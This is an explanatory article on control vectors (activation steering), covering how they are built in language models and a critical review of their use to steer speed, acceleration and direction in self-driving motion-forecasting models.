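# Control vectors for steering motion generators and other non-language transformers

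## What a control vector is and how it is made in language models

A control vector is a fixed list of numbers added to a neural network's internal state while it runs, to shift one property of its output. The network's weights, which are set during training, do not change. Many papers use the term "steering vector" instead, and "activation steering" for the general practice. Researchers have built control vectors for honesty, refusal, sentiment and many chatbot personality traits. When a vector works, scaling it up strengthens the property and subtracting it weakens the property.

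Most of this work concerns language models, but the transformer, the network design behind them, is also used to predict the paths of cars, move robot arms and generate music, video or proteins. The method may carry over to these models, because adding a vector does not depend on the output being words. Whether a vector taken from a language model could be used in another model is a separate and harder question. Language models are still the place to learn the method, because researchers developed it and tested it most rigorously in them.

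### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model begins by splitting text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replacing each token with a list of numbers called its embedding. The lists then go through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the current lists and adds the result to them. This running total is called the residual stream, and Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, compare it to a highway for information and to a shared memory. The value of the residual stream at one token position and one layer is a hidden state, also known as an activation. In GPT-2-XL, an early OpenAI model, a hidden state has 1,600 numbers.

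Inside each layer, attention copies information from some token positions to others, and a small feed-forward network then transforms each position separately. In language models, information flows only forwards along the text. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) show in *Steering LLMs?* that the word "bar" has the same hidden state in "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal", because the words that distinguish the two meanings come later. Anyone who wants a hidden state that reflects a whole sentence therefore records it at or near the last token. After the final layer, the model turns the last token's hidden state into logits, one score for each possible next token, then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

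Steering is easy to carry out because every layer already adds a vector to the residual stream, and a control vector is one more addition to the same sum.

### Concepts as directions

A hidden state of *d* numbers is a point in *d*-dimensional space. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a meaningful concept corresponds, at least approximately, to a direction in that space. If the hypothesis holds for honesty, moving a hidden state along the honesty direction should make the output more honest, whatever else the hidden state represents.

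There is a complication, superposition. A model represents far more concepts than it has dimensions, so their directions cannot all stand at right angles to one another. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, write the situation down as a toy model in which a hidden state is a weighted sum of concept directions:

x = a·v₀ + b₁·v₁ + b₂·v₂ + … + bₘ·vₘ

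Here v₀ is the concept of interest, the other directions are everything else, and only a few of the weights b are nonzero in any one state. An experimenter cannot observe v₀ directly and has to estimate it from a finite set of hidden states. If the examples of honesty happen to be longer or more formal than the examples of dishonesty, the computed direction will mix honesty with length or formality, and adding it to a hidden state will shift those properties as well.

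Jørgensen and Hansen build on the hypothesis but note that Crabbé and van der Schaar contested it in 2022. In practice, each new control vector is a test of the hypothesis for one concept in one model.

### The recipe

The first step is to assemble a contrast set, which is two groups of inputs that differ in one property. For honesty, *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) gave the model statements preceded by an instruction to pretend to be either an honest or a dishonest person. Another common format uses two copies of a question with two possible answers, such as "Is the sky often blue?", and adds "Yes" to one and "No" to the other.

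The experimenter then runs the model on every input and records the hidden states at one layer and one token position. From the two groups of hidden states comes a direction v, by one of the methods below. At run time, when the model is processing some new text, the experimenter replaces the hidden state h at that layer:

h ← h + αv

and lets the remaining layers continue from there. The number α is the steering strength (papers also write it λ or τ). A negative α pushes the other way.

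Most of the variants in use come from three papers published in 2023. Alexander Turner and colleagues introduced activation addition in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. They took a single pair of prompts, subtracted one prompt's hidden state from the other's, and multiplied the difference by a coefficient. They chose the coefficient and the layer by trial and error, and found that the middle layers worked best. With only one pair, the resulting vector also includes any unintended differences between the two prompts.

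Contrastive activation addition, which Nina Rimsky and colleagues presented in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), averages that noise away over many pairs. With N pairs of hidden states h⁺ and h⁻, the vector is

v = (1/N) · Σ (h⁺ᵢ − h⁻ᵢ)

which equals the average of the positive states minus the average of the negative ones. Hence the usual name, difference of means. The number of pairs matters a good deal. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, drew training samples at random, over and over, and compared the resulting vectors by cosine similarity, a measure that is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. With 5 to 30 samples the vectors for one and the same behaviour varied widely. With 200 to 500 they were practically identical, with similarities above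 0.99.

Zou and colleagues did the third step differently. They ran principal component analysis (PCA) on the differences between paired hidden states and used the first component as the control vector. PCA finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of points varies most, which *Representation Learning* (2012) describes as the leading eigenvectors of the covariance matrix. PCA is useful here because it can work without labels. If inputs are paired at random and vary mainly in the chosen concept, the main axis of the differences between their hidden states should represent that concept. Sets of 5 to 128 inputs were typically enough. Zou and colleagues named the procedure linear artificial tomography, by analogy with brain scanning, and used the resulting vector both to read a concept from hidden states and to change it.

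They acknowledged that a fixed vector pushes in the same direction whatever the input, a limit that applies to every method here. As an alternative, they ran each new input under two opposing prompts and used the difference between the two runs as the vector for that input alone. This worked considerably better but required extra computation for each output.

### A worked example in two dimensions

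Suppose each hidden state has only two numbers. Two inputs with the property give the states (3, 1) and (4, 3), and their partners without it give (1, 1) and (2, 2). Subtracting each partner's state gives the differences (2, 0) and (2, 1), and their mean, (2, 0.5), is the difference-of-means vector.

Adding the vector (2, 0.5) to the negative state (1, 1) gives (3, 1.5), which is close to the positive partner (3, 1). The vector also separates the two groups, since its dot products with the positive states (6.5 and 9.5) are higher than those with the negative states (2.5 and 5).

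The principal component depends on whether the differences are measured from zero or from their average. Measured from zero, the two differences are largest along about (0.97, 0.26), which is very nearly parallel to the difference of means. Standard PCA measures variation around the average, so it first subtracts the mean from every point. The differences then become (0, −0.5) and (0, 0.5), and the first principal component is (0, 1).

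This vector is useless. In both pairs the property lies in the first coordinate, but subtracting the mean removed this shared difference and left only the direction in which the pairs differ from each other. Along (0, 1), the positive states score 1 and 3 and the negative states score 1 and 2, so the two groups overlap. Steering the state (1, 1) along this vector with a strength of 2 moves it to (1, 3), which is further from its partner (3, 1) than where it started.

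Zou and colleagues avoid this problem by reversing the sign of every other difference before the analysis. In the example, the differences become (−2, 0) and (2, 1). Their mean is (0, 0.5), and subtracting it gives (−2, −0.5) and (2, 0.5), whose first principal component is about (0.97, 0.24). The shared part now varies in sign, so centring no longer removes it. (They also scale each difference to length one, which is omitted here for simplicity.) PCA does not determine the sign of the component, so (−0.97, −0.24) is an equally valid answer but would steer backwards. They use labelled examples to choose the sign.

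If a methods section mentions only "PCA of the differences", readers can't tell which of two vectors the code computed, and the two can be at right angles. The risk is greatest when all the differences run from negative to positive, as they naturally do in a labelled contrast set.

The example also shows a good contrast set, in which the pair differences all point in nearly the same direction. Each has a cosine similarity of about 0.97 with their mean. The differences between real pairs often agree less, and Braun and colleagues found that the degree of agreement predicts how well the vector will steer. When the differences point in widely varying directions, there may be no single direction to recover by averaging them.

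### Reading a property and changing it

Researchers often test whether a property is present in hidden states before they try to steer it. They usually use a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on hidden states while the model stays fixed. The probe learns a weight vector w and estimates the probability that a hidden state h has the property as sigmoid(h·w), where the sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the probe is highly accurate on new examples, a flat boundary separates the states with the property from those without it.

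A probe can read a property from a model's hidden states even if the model's output doesn't depend on that property. If one coordinate of a layer's hidden states carried the speaker's age, but every later layer multiplied that coordinate by zero, a probe would read age perfectly, yet changing the coordinate would change nothing in the text. Zou and colleagues therefore class reading as evidence of correlation only. Showing that a direction has a causal role requires manipulating it and observing the output, as steering does. A drop in performance when the direction is removed would show that it is necessary, and a recovery when it is restored would show that it is sufficient.

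A second instrument, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), looks for directions without being told which property to seek. It is a small auxiliary network that rewrites a hidden state x as a long list z of feature activations, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the hidden state from that list. In the notation of Jørgensen and Hansen:

z = σ(x·W_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = z·W_dec + b_dec

The encoder matrix W_enc and the offset b_enc determine which features are active, and the function σ sets weak activations to zero. Each row of the decoder matrix W_dec is one feature's direction in hidden-state space and can serve as a control vector. Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² plus a penalty on the number of active features. The list z is much longer than x, with about 131,000 entries in the SAEs that Jørgensen and Hansen used, so concepts that overlap in x because of superposition can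 have separate features in z. A person or another model must then work out what each feature represents.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tests the same methods on detecting concepts and on steering, and shows how much their results differ between the two tasks. It uses 500 concepts and two small open models from Google, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. It measures detection by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a text with the concept scores above a text without it (0.5 is guessing). For steering, a language model rates each output from 0 to 2 on whether it contains the concept, whether it still follows the user's instruction and whether it is fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the score zero.

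| Method | Detection (0–1) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, selected by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, selected by detection score | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear artificial tomography | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| First principal component of the positive states | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The probe detects concepts as well as the difference of means does but steers less than half as well. In the two SAE rows, selecting the feature that best detects the concept raises detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly worsens steering. One probable reason is that a detector can use any difference between the groups, including differences that have no effect on the output. Jørgensen and Hansen give a similar reason for taking feature directions from an SAE's decoder, which has to rebuild hidden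 states, rather than its encoder, which only has to recognise them. The principal component's poor performance is consistent with the worked example, since Wu and colleagues computed it from the centred positive states alone, where it captures how the positive examples differ from one another.

### How reliable steering is in text

In the steering column of the table, prompting beat every vector, and so did LoRA, a light form of retraining that adds small weight matrices (0.615). Increasing the steering strength reduced instruction-following with every method. The best vector in the benchmark, which Wu and colleagues trained by gradient descent for detection and steering together, scored 0.543, so the weakness seems to come more from how people compute directions than from adding them. In 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen got better results by labelling SAE features with the tags that users put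 on Stack Exchange posts and tuning the strength for each feature separately. Their method came close to the LoRA reference but remained below prompting. Some of the gain may come from simpler concept names, which also helped prompting, and they still describe steering through features as controlled damage to the model. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, built difference-of-means vectors for 334 AxBench concepts in a newer and larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. A judge who saw eight steered texts picked the right concept out of ten in 85.6% of cases. This is an easier test because it measures only whether the concept is recognisable, not whether the text still answers the question.

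Averages also hide failures on individual inputs. Braun and colleagues steered Llama-2-7B, a chat model from Meta, on 36 multiple-choice datasets about behaviour and personality, and for roughly one input in three the vector moved the model away from the intended answer. The share ranged from 3% on the best dataset to 50% on the worst. How well steering will work on a dataset is partly predictable. Bhattarai and Alhanai tested six models on 38 datasets and measured steerability as the slope of a calibration curve, which plots the change in output against steering strength. This slope had a correlation of 0.76 with a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the difference of means divided by the total spread within the two groups. In their toy model, where the true direction v₀ is known, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the computed vector matched v₀. *Understanding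 Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) likewise identifies agreement between pairs and separation between groups as predictors of success. These findings are all correlational, and Bhattarai and Alhanai tested only multiple-choice answers, but the ratio takes very little compute and its formula does not require the hidden states to come from text.

### What changes outside text

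For a language model, anyone can write a contrast set by hand. A model that predicts traffic takes recorded positions and a road map as input, so a written prompt can't be used to specify a faster car. Taş and Wagner (2024) brought control vectors to such models in *Words in Motion*, and had to define their classes by measuring the movement in the recordings. Two prompts can be identical except for one word, but a recording of a fast car and one of a slow car will usually also differ in the road and the surrounding traffic, and those differences can affect the vector.

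The absence of prompts can also make control vectors more useful. In text, control vectors fail to beat prompting, and Jørgensen and Hansen point out that language models were trained specifically to follow instructions. Where a model accepts no instructions, the only alternatives to a vector are retraining and editing the input, so a modest effect may be worth having.

Many of these models also produce continuous quantities. Steering a language model changes the scores of possible next tokens, but under greedy decoding the text stays the same if the highest-scoring token doesn't change. A predicted path, by contrast, can shift by a few centimetres. This makes calibration curves much easier to draw, because the effect can be measured in metres or metres per second, without a judge to rate how honest or fluent an output is.

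Finally, some outputs have to be physically possible. Readers notice when oversteered text loses its fluency, but an oversteered trajectory can be smooth and still require a car to slide sideways or turn more tightly than its wheels allow. A test of steering in these models therefore has to check both that the intended property changed and that the vehicle, robot or body could carry out the result.

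## Motion forecasting for self-driving: finding the directions

A self-driving car has to predict where nearby cars, cyclists and pedestrians will be in a few seconds. Motion forecasting models do this using recent movement and a road map. In *Words in Motion*, a paper at the 2025 ICLR machine-learning conference, Taş and Wagner applied control vectors to three of these models. They sorted recorded movements into classes such as low speed and high speed, computed a direction from one class to its opposite, and added that direction to the model's hidden states as it ran.

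No language model is involved at any stage. The forecasters neither receive nor produce text, and the vectors come from their own hidden states. The work is therefore evidence about whether the method carries over from language models, but not about whether a language model's vectors do. The "words" of the title are the classes of motion. Taş and Wagner borrowed the term partly from computer architecture, where a word is a basic unit of data.

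In an early abstract, listed for NeurIPS 2024, Taş and Wagner wrote that they used natural language to divide motion into classes and that their method allowed control "with textual inputs". This wording was easy to misread, because a user could type "faster" only if someone had already attached that label to a vector. The later ICLR abstract no longer mentions textual inputs, and it adds sparse autoencoders and a test on data unlike the training data.

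### The three forecasters

Each model receives a road user's position, orientation, speed and acceleration at a series of recent time steps. It also receives the nearest pieces of the road map, the state of the traffic lights and the movements of up to 48 surrounding road users. For each road user, it returns six possible future paths, each with a confidence. It represents each future position, viewed from above, as a two-dimensional bell curve that includes its uncertainty.

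The model uses small networks to turn data on past motion, the map and traffic lights into separate sets of embeddings. Encoders process these, and a decoder uses attention to combine information from all of them and produce the six paths. Each hidden state has 128 numbers, compared with 1,600 in GPT-2-XL. Taş and Wagner read and steer only the hidden states for past motion.

The models differ in how early they mix motion with everything else:

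- Wayformer, which Nayakanti and colleagues published in 2023, mixes all the inputs in its first attention layers. The hidden states for motion come from before that point, from a three-layer feed-forward network without attention.
- HPTR, by Zhang and colleagues (also 2023), first combines a road user's motion with that of other road users.
- RedMotion, which Wagner, Taş and others published in 2024, keeps motion separate for longest. The first attention layers receive only the road user's own past.

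One worry about contrast sets made from recordings is that fast and slow cars tend to be on different roads. RedMotion's motion encoder has no access to the road, so the vector can pick up only differences in movement. Those differences can still cause problems, as the angles between the finished vectors will show. Where Taş and Wagner name the model in their steering measurements, it is RedMotion, so the evidence from Wayformer and HPTR is mostly about reading properties rather than controlling them.

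The recordings come from two public datasets. Argoverse 2 gives the models 50 time steps of past motion, or 5 seconds. The Waymo Open Motion dataset gives them 11 steps, or 1.1 seconds.

### Turning movement into classes

To define their classes, Taş and Wagner divided each property at fixed thresholds, which they chose by looking at how the data were distributed.

| Property | What they measure | Classes |
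|---|---|---|
| Direction | Sum of the changes in heading (yaw) | Left or right beyond 15°, otherwise straight; stationary objects have their own class |
| Speed | Speed in km/h | Low below 25, moderate from 25 to 50, high above 50, backwards if negative |
| Acceleration | Distance travelled, divided by the distance the road user would have covered at its initial speed | Decelerating below 0.9, accelerating above 1.1, otherwise constant |
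| Agent type | Kind of road user | Pedestrian, vehicle and so on |

The acceleration ratio is less obvious than the others. For a car with initial speed v₀ and constant acceleration a over a time T, it works out as

ratio = 1 + aT / (2v₀)

so the car counts as accelerating when a is greater than 0.2·v₀/T. Assuming that the ratio covers the input window, a car that starts at 10 m/s (36 km/h) needs about 1.8 m/s² to qualify on Waymo but only 0.4 m/s² on Argoverse 2, because the window is longer. The same label thus stands for noticeably different driving in the two datasets. At very low speeds almost any change crosses the threshold: on Waymo, a car creeping along at 1 m/s counts as accelerating at 0.18 m/s².

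The resulting class sizes are uneven, and those on Argoverse 2 are rather strange. In that dataset, 51% of the samples are stationary, 52% are accelerating and 24% are moving backwards, compared with 28% stationary and 4% moving backwards on Waymo. Small tracking errors seem a likelier cause of these differences than the different driving environments Taş and Wagner cite, since it's hard to believe that a quarter of road users were reversing. A parked car with a measured speed slightly below zero would count as moving backwards, and dividing by an initial speed near zero would make the acceleration class close to random. If tracking errors are the cause, many Argoverse 2 labels are noise, which would weaken both the probes and the vectors on that dataset.

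### Reading the classes from hidden states

Before fitting any vectors, Taş and Wagner trained linear probes on the forecaster's hidden states alongside the forecaster itself. They blocked the probes' training signal from reaching the forecaster, so the probes did not affect the hidden states they measured.

On Argoverse 2, the three models reached similar accuracies, though Wayformer did slightly better than the others on acceleration and worse on agent type. On Waymo, where the published results cover RedMotion, accuracy reached 0.80 for direction early in training and kept improving for speed and acceleration. Agent type was the easiest property to read on both datasets.

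Taş and Wagner made the most informative comparison by training RedMotion on each dataset with the same window lengths, 1.1 seconds of past and 8 seconds of future. The speed probe's accuracy was 0.945 on Waymo and 0.753 on Argoverse 2. These numbers look better than they are because the classes are uneven. On Waymo, 62% of samples are in the low-speed class, so always answering "low" would score 0.62, and the probe makes about 86% fewer errors than that. On Argoverse 2, 53% of samples are in the low-speed class. If that share also holds for the shortened recordings, the probe makes only about 47% fewer errors than always answering "low".

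It is also less impressive to read speed from these hidden states than to read honesty from a language model's, because speed, acceleration and orientation are among the encoder's inputs. Probes would work well even if the encoder only passed them along. RedMotion's encoder has three modules in sequence, and probe accuracy was similar after each, as expected if the information was there from the start. The probes show that the encoder keeps these properties in a form that a linear boundary can separate, but they give little reason to think that it computes them from other information.

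Taş and Wagner also checked for representation collapse, a failure in which a network gives every input nearly the same hidden state. They scaled each state to length one and measured the standard deviation of its numbers across inputs, which should be close to 1/√128, or about 0.088, for rich representations. RedMotion and HPTR came close to this value, while Wayformer's feed-forward states varied less.

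### Neural collapse, or only separability?

Taş and Wagner concluded from the probe accuracies that all three models probably show neural collapse, a different and desirable phenomenon despite the similar name. Papyan and colleagues described it in 2020 in classification networks. Late in training, the hidden states of each class move towards their mean, and the class means become equidistant.

Finding this in a forecaster would be surprising. A classifier is trained to tell its classes apart, but these models never receive the motion classes during training. Their loss functions reward accurate positions and confidences (and, in HPTR, accurate headings and velocities).

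To measure collapse more directly, Taş and Wagner used class-distance normalized variance, or CDNV. For two classes with means μ₁ and μ₂ it is

CDNV = (σ₁² + σ₂²) / (2‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²)

where σ² is the average squared distance between a class's hidden states and their mean. When every state sits exactly on its class mean, CDNV is 0. For RedMotion they report 0.95 on Waymo, from a within-class variance of 10.68 and a distance term of 11.24, and 2.46 on Argoverse 2, from 5.73 and 2.32.

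These values are far from collapse, where the distance between states in the same class would be close to zero. On Waymo, the average squared distance between two hidden states from the same class is 2 × 10.68 = 21.4. For two states from different classes it is 21.4 + 11.24 = 32.6, only about 1.5 times as large. On Argoverse 2 the ratio is 1.2.

A linear probe can still do very well under these conditions, because CDNV includes the spread in all 128 dimensions, while a probe needs only one direction that separates the classes. Suppose two equally common classes have the Waymo values and are normally distributed. If their variance is spread evenly over all dimensions, the boundary midway between them lies almost six standard deviations from each mean, and errors are extremely rare. If all of the variance lies along the line between the means, the best flat boundary classifies only about 70%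 of examples correctly. A CDNV near 1 is compatible with both cases, so high probe accuracy is evidence that the classes are separable but not that they have collapsed.

The reported figures may be wrong, because Taş and Wagner call the distance term a "mean distance norm", but the formula uses the squared distance. The reported 0.95 is 10.68 divided by 11.24, which is correct only if 11.24 is already squared. If it is an unsquared distance, the formula gives about 0.08 on Waymo and 1.06 on Argoverse 2, and the Waymo result would be much closer to real collapse.

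Collapse isn't obviously desirable for speed anyway, since it suits categories such as pedestrian and vehicle better than quantities. It would put the means of the low, moderate and high speed classes at equal distances from each other, forming a triangle, so a state moving from low to high would miss the moderate class. Smooth control of speed needs the states to lie along a line in order of speed, with plenty of variation inside each class.

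CDNV may be more useful for predicting how well steering will work. Up to a constant factor, it is the inverse of the signal-to-noise ratio that Bhattarai and Alhanai found to predict steerability in language models. CDNV is lower on Waymo than on Argoverse 2, so vectors should work better on Waymo, and they did. Taş and Wagner suspect that CDNV is higher on Argoverse 2 because its 5-second window allows more kinds of movement than Waymo's 1.1-second window. The longer window can't fully explain the weaker separation, since the probe was still much less accurate on Argoverse 2 when the windows were equally long.

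Taş and Wagner relied most heavily on neural collapse in a 2024 workshop version, whose abstract presents it as the basis of the method. The ICLR abstract omits the term and cites high probing accuracy, which is closer to what they measured. On their project page, they acknowledge that they examined collapse only through probe accuracy and class-distance normalized variance (CDNV).

### Fitting the vectors

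Each contrast set uses samples from the two opposite ends of a property and leaves out those in between, such as samples at moderate speed. The speed vector runs from low to high speed, the acceleration vector from decelerating to accelerating, the direction vector from left to right turns, and the agent vector from pedestrian to vehicle. Contrasting low with high speed did not work well for the Argoverse 2 model with shortened recordings, so Taş and Wagner contrasted low with moderate speed instead.

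For every sample they take the hidden state after the last encoder module (module 2, counting from 0) at the most recent time step, which is closest to the start of the forecast. They subtract the states of one class from those of the other:

dₖ = hₖ⁺ − hₖ⁻

Principal component analysis then reduces all the differences to a single component of 128 numbers, and this is the control vector.

These pairs are much less closely matched than pairs of prompts. A recorded path belongs to only one speed class, so hₖ⁺ and hₖ⁻ have to come from different samples. The method depends on irrelevant differences varying from pair to pair while the difference in the chosen property stays constant.

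Taş and Wagner also do not state whether the analysis subtracts the average difference first, the question raised by the two-dimensional example earlier. They cite Zou and colleagues for this step but do not mention reversing the sign of every other difference, which Zou and colleagues do to keep the shared part from disappearing. Anyone reproducing the vectors would need to check this in the released implementation.

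Successful steering doesn't prove that the analysis preserves the average difference between fast and slow samples. If centring removes that difference, only the variation within each class remains. The high-speed class covers everything above 50 km/h, so the main axis of that variation could well be speed again. Centring that ruins a vector for a yes-or-no property may therefore do little harm to a vector for a quantity, even though the code would not be computing the difference between the classes.

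At run time, the vector goes into the hidden state of every past time step:

hᵢ ← hᵢ + τv

with i from 0 to 10 on Waymo and from 0 to 49 on Argoverse 2. The steering strength τ is the same at each step, although the vector comes from the last step alone. Adding it everywhere presumably avoids an inconsistent history, in which a car is slow for a second and then suddenly fast. In effect, steering changes the past that the decoder works from. The map and traffic-light embeddings stay as they were, so the decoder can still fit the altered motion to the actual road.

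### Refining the vectors with a sparse autoencoder

Taş and Wagner then tried to get cleaner vectors by doing the subtraction among the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). They expected sparse features to separate the motion properties better than raw hidden states do. The procedure has three steps. The encoder first turns each hidden state H⁺ into a list of feature activations:

S⁺ = ReLU(W_enc(H⁺ − b_dec) + b_enc)  (1)

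ReLU sets negative values to zero. The same formula gives S⁻ from H⁻. Principal component analysis then runs on the differences between the two sets of activations:

V′ = PCA(S⁺ − S⁻)  (2)

Finally, the decoder converts the result back into a vector the size of a hidden state:

V = W_dec·V′ + b_dec  (3)

The autoencoder is not needed once V has been computed, and steering at run time only requires adding V. A forecast for eight road users took 51.08 milliseconds with steering and 50.21 without.

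SAEs used on language models have far more features than the hidden state has dimensions, but Taş and Wagner settled on 128 features, the same as the size of the hidden state. They trained SAEs with 512, 256, 128, 64, 32 and 16 features, for 10,000 epochs each. The 256-feature SAE reconstructed hidden states slightly better than the 128-feature one (an error of 1.38 against 1.56), but the 128-feature SAE gave the most even change in speed as they varied the steering strength. The benefit of using an SAE here therefore doesn't come from having more features than dimensions.

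They justify the return to hidden-state size with the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which concerns projecting points into fewer dimensions while roughly preserving the distances between them. The lemma doesn't seem to apply, because the decoder doesn't reduce the number of dimensions with 128 features and increases it with 64 or fewer. The method doesn't depend on the lemma, though, since any decoder matrix of the right shape produces a vector of the right size.

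The bias b_dec in equation (3) is a more serious problem. When an SAE reconstructs a hidden state, the bias belongs there, because the encoder subtracted it in equation (1). A control vector, however, represents a difference between states, and in a difference between two decoded states the bias cancels:

(W_dec·S⁺ + b_dec) − (W_dec·S⁻ + b_dec) = W_dec·(S⁺ − S⁻)

Equation (3) adds the offset b_dec back, so every refined vector contains it, whether the vector represents speed or direction. Steering at strength τ then moves the hidden state by τ·b_dec in addition to the intended change. Leaving out the last term of equation (3) would fix this. As the equations stand, any comparison between plain and refined vectors mixes the effect of using sparse features with the effect of the added offset.

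Taş and Wagner also tried different autoencoders while keeping the basic procedure the same. They replaced ReLU with JumpReLU, which sets all activations below a small threshold to zero, and built versions with convolutional layers and with MLPMixer layers. For comparison, they fitted vectors with a Koopman autoencoder, which has no sparsity penalty and instead learns a space where multiplying one time step by a fixed matrix gives the next. Plain fully connected SAEs gave the best results on most measures.

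### How distinct the vectors are

The angles between the four vectors show how far each is specific to the property it is named after. Two random directions in 128 dimensions are nearly always within about 15° of a right angle. Taş and Wagner report these angles for the plain vectors and for those from the 128-feature SAE:

| Pair | Plain PCA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and acceleration | 11.5° | 9.5° |
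| Speed and agent type | 10.9° | 7.8° |
| Acceleration and agent type | 6.8° | 7.0° |
| Speed and direction | 122.6° | 120.6° |
| Acceleration and direction | 126.8° | 122.9° |
| Agent type and direction | 128.7° | 125.8° |

The angles in the table limit how much the decoder bias could have distorted the refined vectors. A very long shared offset would make all four point almost the same way, but the direction vector is more than 120° from the others. If the decoded vectors are equally long before the offset is added, the offset can be at most about 1.1 times their length, which could still be substantial. In five of the six pairs, the refined vectors are two to four degrees closer together than the plain ones. A shared offset would tend to have this effect, but the sparse features could too.

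The bigger concern is that speed, acceleration and agent type have almost the same vector. An angle of 11.5° corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.98. The SAE doesn't separate the three, and one method's speed vector is about equally far (19° to 20°) from the other method's speed, acceleration and agent vectors. Taş and Wagner expected the similarity, since speeding up, accelerating and changing from a pedestrian into a vehicle all mean faster movement. Their explanation is reasonable, but the similarity weakens the claim that the vectors are separately interpretable. An engineer who applies the agent vector and sees a faster path can't tell whether the model is treating a pedestrian as a vehicle or as a faster pedestrian.

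The contrast sets probably help explain why the vectors are only 7° to 12° apart. Pedestrians don't move at 50 km/h, so the high-speed class contains none of them, while the low-speed class contains nearly all of them. The speed vector therefore partly represents the difference between vehicles and pedestrians, which is what the agent vector represents. Taş and Wagner tested whether their features were correlated and found no high correlation, but that result is hard to reconcile with such small angles. Centring could also contribute. If the analysis removes the average difference, each contrast set yields the main axis of variation within its classes, and that axis might be similar for several properties.

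The direction vector has a milder version of the same problem. It lies at 122.6° from the speed vector, so pushing towards the right also pushes towards lower speed. This may be because right turns are tighter where people drive on the right, and drivers take them more slowly. The link between the two vectors may explain why, in one example, strong rightward steering brought a left-turning vehicle to a standstill, although Taş and Wagner suggest that the push cancelled the left turn and left the model with a past in which the vehicle was virtually stationary.

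Better-matched contrast sets could separate these explanations. One set could compare fast vehicles only with slow vehicles, and another could compare accelerating cars only with decelerating cars that started at the same speed. If the vectors were still nearly parallel, the likely reason would be that the forecaster itself represents these properties along one shared direction.

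## Motion forecasting for self-driving: what steering changed

On the Waymo dataset, adding the speed vector to RedMotion's hidden states smoothly raises or lowers the predicted speed by up to half. On Argoverse 2, a speed vector made in nearly the same way can hardly lower the predicted speed. Taş and Wagner measured the effect of steering only for speed. They show example forecasts for acceleration and direction, and for agent type they report only the angles between its vector and the others.

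### Examples of steered forecasts

In one Waymo example, the model predicts that a vehicle will turn right. Steering with the speed vector at τ = −32 lowers the predicted speed. At τ = 100, steering raises the speed but also changes the route. Taş and Wagner attribute the new route to the model fitting the path to the lanes. This is plausible, because the decoder still has the original map, and a car going too fast for a corner will probably drive straight on.

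In an Argoverse 2 example with a vehicle at an intersection, the acceleration vector slows the vehicle much more strongly than it speeds it up. Setting τ to −20 causes strong deceleration, while setting it to 100 causes only moderate acceleration. Taş and Wagner's project page has a slider that lets visitors vary τ from −100 to 100 for one vehicle or for every road user in the scene at once.

In the ICLR abstract, Taş and Wagner write that steering preserves "the feasibility of predictions". Their evidence is the example plots, which look like driving. But a plot of a whole intersection is too coarse to show a car slipping half a metre sideways, and they did not measure how sharply the steered paths turn or brake. Their closest measurement is an overlap rate, discussed below, which measures collisions with other road users, not whether a vehicle could follow the path.

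### The calibration curve for speed

To get beyond single scenes, Taş and Wagner varied τ and plotted the relative change in predicted speed. They kept the part of the curve between −50% and +50%, because this covers roughly one standard deviation of ordinary speeds on either side of the mean. (For vehicles they give a mean of about 12 m/s and a standard deviation of 5 m/s, for cyclists 7 and 3, and for pedestrians 1.5 and 0.7.) They then used three measures of how straight the curve is:

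- The Pearson correlation is 1 if the points lie on any rising straight line, whatever its slope.
- The coefficient of determination, R², compares the points with a reference line. It is 1 if they all lie on the line, and zero or less if the line predicts them no better than their average does.
- The straightness index comes from research on animal tracks. It is the direct distance between the two ends of the curve divided by the length of the curve itself.

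The table lists their results for some of the vectors, all for speed on Waymo. The squared Pearson correlation column is an addition to their results. It gives the R² that each curve would have if the reference were its own best-fitting line.

| How the vector was made | Pearson | Pearson squared | R² as reported | Straightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PCA | 0.988 | 0.976 | 0.969 | 0.981 |
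| SAE with 128 features (ReLU) | 0.993 | 0.986 | 0.984 | 0.988 |
| SAE with 128 features (JumpReLU) | 0.993 | 0.986 | 0.986 | 0.988 |
| SAE whose decoder reuses the encoder's weights | 0.987 | 0.974 | 0.971 | 0.980 |
| Convolutional SAE, kernel size 64 (ReLU) | 0.986 | 0.972 | 0.383 | 0.991 |
| Convolutional SAE, kernel size 64 (JumpReLU) | 0.987 | 0.974 | 0.861 | 0.978 |
| Koopman autoencoder | 0.991 | 0.982 | −0.057 | 1.000 |

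The Koopman autoencoder has the worst R² in the table but the best straightness. Both numbers are mostly a result of units.

The Koopman vector is very long, so τ between about −0.08 and 0.06 covers the whole range from −50% to +50%. Taş and Wagner remark that R² improves when τ matches the percentage change one to one, so they presumably measure R² against the line on which τ = 30 gives +30%. A best-fitting line would give 0.982, so the reported R² can't come from one. For values of τ this small, the one-to-one line predicts almost no change, and R² is near zero. Dividing the Koopman vector by about 700 would raise its R² to roughly 0.98 without changing the steering it can produce.

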